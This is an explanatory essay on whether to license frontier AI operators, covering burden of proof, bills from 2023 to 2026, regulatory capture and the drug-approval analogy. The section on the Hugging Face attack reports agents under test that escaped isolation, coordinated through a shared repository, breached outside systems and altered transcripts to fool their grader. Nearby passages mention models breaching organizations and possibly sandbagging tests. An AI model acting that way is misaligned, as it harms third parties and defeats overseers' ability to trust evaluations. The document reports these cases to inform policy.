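# Licensing AI operators: safety default or concentration of power?

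## What licensing AI would mean, and what is in dispute

A license is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Whoever grants it can also refuse it, attach conditions or take it back. Surgeons, pilots and nuclear plants operate under licenses, and since 2023 legislators, companies and researchers have proposed licensing the most capable artificial intelligence too. At a 2023 Senate hearing, Lindsey Graham backed "an agency that issues a license and can take it away", according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023).

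The systems at issue are frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A developer trains a model, and an operator runs it or offers it to users. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, do both. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can then run and alter the model.

The United States already licenses some AI. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024. An examiner can test a program that reads scans on that one task, but a frontier model has no particular task, so it is much harder to say what it would have to do to pass.

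A good test would not settle the deeper disagreement, which is about whether only approved operators should be allowed to build, run or release powerful AI. One view is that this rule is the safe place to start. The other is that it moves power from some people to others, and so needs its own justification.

### From liability to prohibition

Legal controls on AI differ mainly in when the state intervenes and whether it can refuse permission. At one end of the range is liability, under which a developer needs no prior approval and courts deal with any harm afterwards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) is critical of central regulators, but it describes a case that punishment after the fact handles badly, in which criminals use AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law punishes only the fraudsters, the police must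 pursue every case and the developer has little reason to prevent the next one.

Registration means having to notify an authority of an activity that is otherwise allowed. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national registry for frontier models. Developers would report how much computing power and data they used to train a model, the sources of the data, the number of parameters, the tests they ran and what they know about the risks. The registry would keep this information confidential and would not set standards or require particular tests.

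Disclosure laws require developers to inform the public as well, and audit laws require outside checks. Some American states have begun to adopt both. Tam's *United States* describes a California act, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. A stronger measure is the power to halt a system already in use. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

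Prior approval means an operator may begin only after an official agrees, while prohibition means nobody may begin. Bills introduced in September 2026 would ban artificial superintelligence, and the House version would set prison terms of up to 20 years for some reckless breaches, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Of these, only prior approval is licensing in the ordinary sense. If the operator can file a form and carry on without waiting for approval, the rule is registration, disclosure or audit, even if the form is long.

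A scheme called registration can still work like licensing, though. Guha and colleagues give the example of pesticides, which American law requires to be "registered", but only after the Environmental Protection Agency has weighed their costs and benefits. Hadfield's registry would resemble licensing once a model was registered. Commercial buyers would have to check that the model's registration was valid, perhaps every time they used it. If officials found a serious enough danger, they could suspend the registration, which would immediately close the legal market for the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" and counts it as an advantage. It may well be one, but it also means that developers who entered the market freely could stay in it only with a permission that officials can withdraw.

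In de facto licensing, no law requires permission, but operators cannot safely act without it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, applies the term to the Trump administration's arrangement for frontier models, even though the June 2026 executive order explicitly disclaims mandatory licensing. Voluntary schemes could also become de facto licensing. Ball proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they opt in to certification by an approved private body. The more ruinous those lawsuits were for developers who declined, the less voluntary certification would be.

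### Who has to ask

Li (2026) wrote in *AI's new gatekeepers* that by July 2026 governments increasingly wanted a say in when frontier systems are released, who may use them and which capabilities stay restricted. A license that covers one of these may not cover the others at all, because each affects different people.

| The license attaches to | Who asks permission | Who carries on without asking |
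|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, before the computation starts | Anyone running a model that already exists |
| Internal use | A developer putting its own unreleased model to work | Anyone outside the company running a released model |
| Release | Whoever wants to offer or publish the model | A developer who keeps the model in-house |
| Hosting | The cloud company or data center | Someone running a small model on a private machine |
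| Access | The user, or the operator on the user's behalf | A developer still training the model |
| Chips | The buyer or seller of the processors | Anyone who already owns enough of them |

Most proposals would require a license at release, which leaves out developers who never release their models. OpenAI researchers whose work Guha and colleagues discuss have argued that training may need a license too, since a thief could steal the finished model, or the company could use it privately and sell only what it produces. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap. It covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI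 had not released. The bill would therefore probably not have covered the breach that prompted it.

Licensing can also extend beyond developers. Microsoft has proposed licenses for the data centers that host large models as well as for the models. Governments can also control access to models. Anthropic said that American export restrictions had halted access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, and it restored access on July 1, after the government lifted them (dates from The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Chips attract regulators because hardware is easier to track than software, which crosses borders almost unnoticed.

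A licensing law must define which models or companies it covers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed safety plans and legal duties rather than a license, and it applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. They would rather base coverage on the company, for instance on its yearly spending on AI research, so that the rule covers everything a large developer does. But a small firm with an unexpectedly strong model would then escape the rule. Guha and colleagues raise that worry about a Senate bill to license only dominant platforms, noting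 that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

### Three kinds of concentrated power

People who warn that AI will concentrate power mean different kinds of power. Some mean market power, where a few firms sell what everyone needs and so control prices and terms. Others mean state power, a government's ability to compel and forbid. Still others mean power over capability, which is control of the strongest AI systems, whether or not the owner sells anything.

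A rule can reduce one kind of concentration and increase another. Suppose a ministry licenses AI operators and refuses renewal to any firm with more than a fifth of the customers. The market is then divided among at least five firms, but all of them depend on the ministry's goodwill. Suppose instead that the legislature abolishes the ministry and every power to inspect. State power falls, but one company then trains a system far more capable than any other and uses it only for its own research. Capability is now concentrated in that company, although its market share is zero because it sells the system to nobody. If a court orders the company to publish the model's weights, the capability spreads in principle, but the model is so large that only three cloud companies have the machines to run it, and they split the market.

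The claim that licensing concentrates power can't be checked until it specifies what kind of power. There is some evidence that licensing concentrates market power, mostly by analogy. Guha and colleagues draw on research into occupational licensing and drug approval, where compliance costs keep newcomers out, and infer that AI licensing could leave economic power with a few large companies. Hadfield describes how medieval rulers gave guilds the exclusive right to practice a trade, which increased both market power and state power because the gains went partly to guild members and partly, through taxes, to the ruler.

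The evidence on state power complicates both sides' arguments. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects, on libertarian grounds, that the American executive can already impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without a specific statute, fixed thresholds or published reasons. This is a reason not to trust officials with more discretion, but it also suggests that refusing to pass a licensing law does not stop officials from intervening, and that a statute with published criteria might constrain them more than they are constrained now.

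### Burden, standard and default

The burden of proof is the duty to supply the justification, and whoever bears it loses if nobody supplies any. The standard of proof is how strong the justification has to be. The default is the rule that applies unless someone gives enough justification for departing from it. People debating licensing tend to confuse these three, and a little arithmetic helps to distinguish them.

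A license that puts the burden of proof on the developer can be more permissive than a rule that puts it on the state, depending on the risk threshold in each. Suppose tests that everyone accepts put a finished model's chance of causing a catastrophe at 5 percent. The developer could release it under a license that requires proof that the risk is below 10 percent. The state could block it under a rule that requires proof of a risk above 1 percent, but not under one that requires proof of a risk above 50 percent.

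If there are no tests and nobody can prove whether a model is safe, the model is released when the state bears the burden of proof, whatever the required percentage, and withheld when the developer bears it. The burden of proof therefore decides the uncertain cases, and there may be a great many of those with a new technology.

Two American bills show how much the drafting matters. A draft that Anthropic has pitched to lawmakers leaves the burden with the government. The Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. The American AI Security Act would instead have the National Security Agency review covered models before release, which would generally depend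 on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations. The agency would get 30 days and at most 30 more. This is a lenient form of licensing because the developer could deploy if the government missed its deadline, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes, whereas a stricter license would block release until the government approved it.

### Two positions and one slippery word

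Defenders of licensing point out that governments already require approval for other dangerous work. Patients cannot tell beforehand whether an unlicensed surgeon is competent, and governments do not take a nuclear company's word for its safety procedures. They argue that frontier models call for similar treatment, for three reasons. First, developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. Hadfield observes that governments, the public and even most academic scientists know largely what the companies have chosen to tell them. Second, the people at risk may never have agreed to the risk or even used the product. Third, the right to sue offers little protection against harm that is irreversible or greater than the company could pay for. If dangerous technology normally needs approval, they conclude, licensing is ordinary prudence, and a developer who wants an exemption should have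 to justify it.

Critics reply that requiring permission gives lasting power to whoever grants it. That body can refuse for reasons unrelated to danger, and may keep the power after the danger has passed. Ball worries that schools, hospitals, lawyers, banks and media companies all stand to lose something to AI, and that a single general-purpose regulator would give them one place to lobby for slowing it down, even without corrupt officials or scheming AI companies. A language model also differs from a reactor because people use it to write, learn and argue, so on this view a permission requirement needs special justification. Ball nonetheless accepts that free societies have a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of new capabilities. He disagrees with defenders of licensing less about the goal than about whether a central official's permission is the right way to pursue it.

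Either side can present its preferred rule as the neutral one, and "neutral" has at least three meanings. One is that the rule favors no religion, politics or way of life. A license that tested only whether a model helps people build biological weapons would come close to meeting that standard, but it wouldn't if it also required "responsible" answers on contested political questions.

A rule may instead be called neutral because it leaves nobody worse off, but none of the candidates does that. Licensing hurts developers who have to wait, small firms that give up and the customers who would have used their products, while going without it leaves people exposed to harm from unlicensed models. The weapons test just imagined could treat every company the same and still close the one that cannot afford to take it.

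"Neutral" may instead mean only the starting point against which everything else counts as an intervention. Someone who starts from free activity sees the license as the intervention, while someone who starts from a right not to be endangered without consent sees the unlicensed release that way. Neither can show that their starting point is correct just by assuming it. Philosophers discuss this difficulty as the problem of baselines.

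Much of the argument over licensing switches between these meanings. A defender shows that the criteria are technical and apply to everyone, which establishes impartiality, and then concludes that licensing needs no special justification. That follows only if licensing is also the right place to start. A critic shows that licensing is expensive and shuts people out, and then concludes that not requiring a license is neutral, although an unlicensed model may also harm people who never chose to use it.

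## Proposals to license frontier developers, 2023 to 2026

At the 2023 Senate hearing where Graham backed a licensing agency, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a similar one. It would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. Altman also asked the senators not to burden smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects.

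Nine days later Microsoft published *Governing AI*, the blueprint for licensing data centers as well as models. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a short framework for a law. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and would have the power to audit those companies.

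*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) offered the fullest defense of the idea that year. Its 24 authors included Hadfield and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all endorsed every claim. The paper gave three reasons why frontier models would be hard to control through ordinary regulation. A model can turn out to have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted or noticed. Once the public is using it, the developer can't reliably prevent misuse. And the abilities can spread quickly to people who ignore the safeguards.

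Because nobody can tell beforehand which models will be dangerous, Anderljung and colleagues wanted the rules to cover any model that could be, starting with the next generation of state-of-the-art systems. A regulator would then need to show only that a model belonged to a class that could be dangerous, not that the model itself was dangerous.

"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, treated licensing as one option among several. A government could license deployment, and potentially development, or give a supervisory authority the power to punish developers who broke safety standards. The paper also warned against overregulation, admitted that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute, and listed centralized control of AI and the abuse of government power among the dangers of its own approach.

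### Affirmative safety

Akash Wasil and colleagues defined the burden of proof more precisely in *Affirmative Safety* (2024). A regulator would set a maximum acceptable level for each major risk. Before training or deploying a high-risk system, the developer would have to present adequate evidence that doing so would keep each risk below that level.

The technical evidence would cover how the model behaves in tests, what researchers can find out about its internal workings, and how the developer trained it. The rest would concern the company, including its security against theft, its safety culture and its ability to respond in an emergency.

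Affirmative safety would require more than passing an evaluation. Suppose evaluators try for a month to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and fail. The model may be harmless, but the evaluators may also have been unskilled, or the model may have recognized the test and held back. The developer would have to address those other explanations too.

One argument for putting the burden there starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that this privilege is justified only where insurance, bonds or compensation funds can compensate victims. None of these could cover a catastrophe for humanity, so the article calls for public licensing. It also questions whether companies can restrain themselves, because Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion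 to computing infrastructure over a decade, about 80 percent of which is non-cancellable. The argument is strong for disasters of that size, but it doesn't show that a model needs a license if the worst harm it could plausibly cause is insurable fraud.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, think that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. They were criticizing a later plan of Amodei's, but their objection applies at least as strongly to affirmative safety. If nobody can make a sound safety case, a strict regulator has to refuse every application. A regulator unwilling to do that will accept weaker evidence, and companies will then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

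Defenders can reply that refusing a license is right when nobody knows whether a system is safe. This position is consistent, but it amounts to a moratorium until the science improves, and they should defend it as one.

### The proposals of 2026

For several years Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put most of his effort into disclosure laws, a weaker remedy than licensing. Anthropic backed them because stricter rules written before the risks were clear might create paperwork and miss the real dangers. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had shown that frontier systems threaten cybersecurity.

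Anthropic's CEO wanted to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. Qualified outsiders, from a government agency or authorized private bodies, would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those risks, and the law would need protections against political favoritism. He said tougher rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted to go further than President Trump's executive order.

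Amodei left the burden of proof unclear. In one place he proposed blocking models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which suggests that the developer must pass tests before release, as an aircraft maker must. In another he said the government may block a model once it has determined that the risk is unacceptable. If the tests were inconclusive, the model would stay off the market under the first wording but could be released under the second.

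Amodei's outline of November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was tougher. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he now wanted the law to slow development. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarizes the plan. Developers would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, before using it internally, and before releasing it. Evaluators with access like that of employees would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors do in banks. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and safety requirements for models above them, and it would block the training or deployment of any model that did not meet the requirements, without having to find that danger was imminent.

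The outline also included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop later ones. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that even the longer wait would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement, as Common Dreams reports.

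The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill from Jay Obernolte, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. A developer that, over 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI would count as "large" and would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer would also have to hire a licensed evaluator to report at least every six months on whether its safeguards were adequate.

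The bill requires large developers to register and pay a fee, in a clause worded like a license requirement. They "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the clause gives no official the power to reject it because the model is dangerous. The evaluators do need a license, which the Commerce Department could refuse or revoke.

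The Secretary of Commerce could stop a developer only by emergency order, and only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. The developer could not normally go to court until the order was final, so for the first weeks the government would mainly be reviewing its own decision. The court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

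Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September 2026. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites a Reuters story, the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

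Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress put comprehensive rules in place.

| Proposal | What would stop a developer | Is it licensing? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | Failing outside tests, or an official finding of unacceptable risk | Yes, if the developer must pass before release |
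| Amodei, November 2026 | Failing safety requirements above a capability threshold | Yes, in substance |
| FRONTIER Act (House of Representatives) | An emergency order over an imminent catastrophe | No for developers, yes for evaluators |
| Senate draft (Stan) | An official judgment that the model is unsafe | Unclear without a text |
| Sanders–Casar bill (Common Dreams) | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI | No, it is prohibition |

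Several of these plans would let the government "block" a model, a word that covers both refusing a license and issuing an emergency order.

### How licensing could serve the licensed

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape and benefit from the regulation meant to restrain them. The argument that licensing would lead to capture predates the 2026 bills.

The argument that licensing concentrates power begins with fixed costs. Suppose audits, reports and security reviews cost every developer a hypothetical $50 million over three years. That would be 0.5% of the budget of a company spending $10 billion on AI in that time, but half the budget of one spending $100 million, which would probably give up.

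The agency then needs people who understand frontier models, most of whom work or have worked at a few companies. Those companies also run the most developed safety programs, so an agency with a deadline is likely to write its standards around what they already do. They would then have to change little and would have good reason to defend the rules, which may not suit a rival that builds or releases its models differently. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give officials 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and each framework would have to explain how the developer incorporates widely accepted industry practices.

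Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made a version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues, who had thanked him for his comments on their paper. Beyond the effect on market share, he worried that if AI is as powerful as advocates of licensing believe, restricting it to approved organizations would give them enormous power over everyone else. This objection should therefore carry more weight with people who take the danger more seriously.

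Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, added a practical objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). Training costs fall over time, so a licensing requirement that covers a few companies today would later have to cover many more or leave dangerous models unlicensed. They also thought concentration could make AI less safe, because if thousands of products depend on the same two or three models, a single flaw affects all of them.

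Critics revived the argument after Amodei's essays. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* compares his proposals with the railroads' campaign for published rates, which stopped members of the cartel from secretly undercutting one another. It argues that slowing the frontier would let the leading companies cut their spending without fear that a rival would overtake them. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. This complaint isn't quite fair to the June essay, which asks for protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions but doesn't describe them.

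The American Conservative reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and says it takes no money from AI companies, has received funding from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of its CEO, Dario Amodei. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If this account is accurate, these are conflicts of interest that a licensing law should address, but they do not show that either evaluator has been lenient with Anthropic.

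The FRONTIER Act at least includes provisions to address the problem. An evaluator would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry to get a license, and would lose the license if a material change compromised that independence. Government auditors would report every year on whether the market for evaluators was competitive. However, most experts have worked for or with an AI company, so too few qualified people might pass the independence test.

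### Small firms and lobbyists

Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his advocacy attracts accusations of regulatory capture. Hot Air quotes his reply that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". This answers part of the objection, because under the FRONTIER Act a company with $100 million to spend would not need a yearly audit or a licensed evaluator, and it would have no obligations if it never trained a model above 10²⁶ operations.

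Hot Air also carries a complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a hundredth of what today's frontier models supposedly use. That threshold alone might cover many smaller developers. But Anthropic's June framework also required more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If the sample bill kept those conditions, the complaint is mostly mistaken.

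Exemptions can also cover the wrong company. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory could spend $20 billion on a model, sell nothing, and so avoid the safety framework, the audit and the evaluator. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. But it would have the kind of private power over capability that should worry people who fear concentration. Anthropic's proposal would cover this laboratory because passing either a revenue test or a spending test is enough.

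The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. This protects small firms from a regulator that wants to expand its authority, but officials could do nothing about a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous. This is the weakness Ball and Ramakrishnan see in rules based on computing power.

Exempting small firms also doesn't answer the argument that licensing could help large firms form a cartel. The American Conservative recalls that during the Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high and include only firms with at least 50 employees. The exemption for smaller firms did not make the plan harmless. Similarly, a license required of only six AI companies could exempt every startup and still help the six avoid competing with one another.

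Anthropic's lobbying has differed from what Amodei's November essay proposes. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research institute LawAI, liked much of the essay but noted that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October, Common Dreams reports. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws. It appears to be the bill, already described, that would make the Commerce Department prove an imminent danger to a federal judge. Amodei's essay asks for nearly the opposite. He wants an agency that can act before danger is imminent, and he opposes broad limits on state law, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the blogger thezvi.

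Anthropic's promotion of this bill is hard to reconcile with the theory that it wanted a strict license to shut out its rivals. Bullock's explanation is that the company wants to race ahead with as little democratic oversight as possible, whatever its chief executive writes. Altman's record also fits the cartel theory badly. In May 2025, when OpenAI was far bigger than it had been in 2023, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

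So people who say "capture" may mean that the leading companies want heavy rules that only they can afford, or that they want light rules that leave them free. Lawmakers could prevent the first by rejecting licensing, and the second by passing a stronger law than the companies ask for. Judging by the October draft, the second meaning seems to better describe Anthropic's lobbying so far, but that is only one bill, and Amodei has since promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so Anthropic may soon have to support or oppose actual legislation.

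### Who pays for a license

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas estimated the effects of licensing in ordinary occupations by comparing those that some American states license and others do not. They found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. On average, it reduced an occupation's surplus, the net benefit to workers and consumers, by 12 percent. Workers bore 70 percent of the loss and consumers 30 percent.

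For an occupation with a surplus of $100 million, licensing would cost workers $8.4 million and consumers $3.6 million. Consumers lost relatively little because they valued the licensed service more, which offset about 80 percent of the price increase. Workers earned more, but the increase covered only about 60 percent of the cost of the required training.

Most of the loss fell on the workers, which complicates the simplest account of regulatory capture, in which license holders gain and their customers pay. An existing practitioner who never had to retrain might still gain. The nearest equivalent in AI is a large developer that already has a safety department.

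But the 12 percent is a poor guide to the losses an AI license would cause. Kleiner and Soltas studied occupations that only some states license, and the case for a license is likely to be weakest in these, unlike surgery, which every state licenses. An occupation also has thousands of workers who can move or retrain, while frontier AI has a handful of companies. And the estimate counts only workers and consumers, while the main argument for licensing AI is that it would protect bystanders, so the estimate would miss the benefit of preventing even a small chance of disaster among them. The study is better evidence that licensing can do more harm than good when the danger is modest, and that mandatory training may not improve quality enough to justify the requirement.

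### Would the license have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, an internal benchmark that measures how well a model exploits software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to The American Conservative, they began communicating through a software repository that their test environments shared, broke into Hugging Face together, and then altered the transcripts of their activity to fool the automated grader.

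In an investigation published that August, METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. The American Conservative argues that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked.

A licensing agency would almost certainly have approved OpenAI, which had money, safety staff, published policies and long experience with frontier models. A license for release would not have covered unreleased models, a gap the AI Kill Switch Act also has. A license for training might not have helped either, because the failure was in how the company isolated its agents during a test, and an examiner studying the training plan could easily have missed it.

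Prompt reporting has limits here too. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13 and says the company discovered on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning of it, so it would have had no effect during the week before OpenAI made that discovery.

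Anthropic had a similar failure. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. That a company is a leading developer, with the resources to satisfy an examiner, is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. A licensing scheme that mostly checks who the applicant is would have missed both failures.

The companies whose agents did this damage were among the few with models capable of it. That is a reason to aim the rules at them, and it means the incidents don't show that small or unlicensed developers are safer. The incidents do suggest that the conditions attached to a license matter more than the decision to grant one. An inspector who regularly checked whether test environments were isolated might have found the shared repository. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's outline could do this work, but so could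 inspectors under a law that required no license. A license adds the threat of revocation, which is credible only if a government would shut down a company that businesses, and perhaps the government's own armed forces, had come to depend on.

### What the public wants

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. In a survey the same year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 64 percent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Requiring that proof before development is close to affirmative safety.

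In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 58 percent of Americans were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent were more worried that it would go too far. But 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. Many people evidently want the government to regulate AI even though they expect it to do so badly. This can be rational if the alternative is to leave regulation to the companies, but it is hardly an endorsement of letting one agency decide who may build AI.

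These surveys did not include a choice between a license, an audit law and an emergency power, and few respondents were likely to know the difference. The November midterms are even harder to interpret. Stanton reports the view that voters showed they were "unhappy about AI", but people can be unhappy about their jobs or a nearby data center without having an opinion about frontier models.

Public opinion matters in deciding how large a chance of disaster is acceptable, because the public bears the risk. Science may eventually estimate the chance that a model causes a disaster, but experts can't decide for everyone else whether to accept it. If most people reject the risk, a company needs a better reason for taking it than its own confidence. An agency would still need another way to measure the danger, and it would still have to treat rejected developers fairly.

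## Drug approval: weighing the two kinds of error

Economists have studied drug approval for more than fifty years, so it is a good place to see what happens when a government puts the burden of proof on the applicant.

American drug companies did not always bear that burden. In 1937, S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavor, appearance and smell, but not whether it was toxic. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for an approval system for AI models, recounts that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve what was left.

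Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA then had 60 days to object, according to *Certified Safe*, or at most 180, according to the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). If it missed the deadline, the company could sell the drug. The American AI Security Act would treat AI developers in much the same way.

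The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 removed the deadline, so companies had to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug. The amendments also required "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, according to an interview in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. They let the agency change or stop clinical trials as well.

### What thalidomide showed

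Thalidomide, a sleeping pill, was already on sale in dozens of countries when a company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, refused to approve it because the evidence was inadequate. The company constantly pressured her and kept sending what it considered proof of safety, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which turned out to affect thousands of babies.

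Kelsey only had to find that the company hadn't shown thalidomide was safe, not that the drug caused birth defects. If the law had required the FDA to prove danger, the agency would have had little evidence for about a year, while doctors prescribed the drug. This is one of the strongest arguments for putting the burden of proof on the maker.

Thalidomide is a weaker argument for the 1962 amendments, even though the scandal helped to pass them. As Peltzman points out, the FDA had kept the drug off the market under the old law. Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings had begun in 1959 with a different complaint, that companies were charging high prices for new drugs that might not work. Thalidomide exposed one gap in the old law, because the company had given the drug to some American doctors as an experiment, with little supervision. *Certified Safe* counts 17 abnormal births in the United States.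 The new power over clinical trials addressed that gap, but the requirement to prove effectiveness did not.

### What the 1962 amendments cost

From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year that contained a chemical never sold before. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1. To estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962. The model predicted new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already introduced. When he extended it past 1962, it predicted about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

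Losing those drugs would not matter if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually abandon a drug that didn't work, so he compared the market shares of new drugs one year and four years after their introduction. Drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had an average share of 8.3 percent at both points. He concluded that patients had wasted very little on ineffective drugs, about $0.4 million on one year's new drugs during their first year on the market. The same drugs were worth $43 million more to patients than they cost.

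After adding up the benefits over later years, he estimated that the amendments cost consumers $330 million to $400 million a year, as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions would. He warned against taking the figures too literally.

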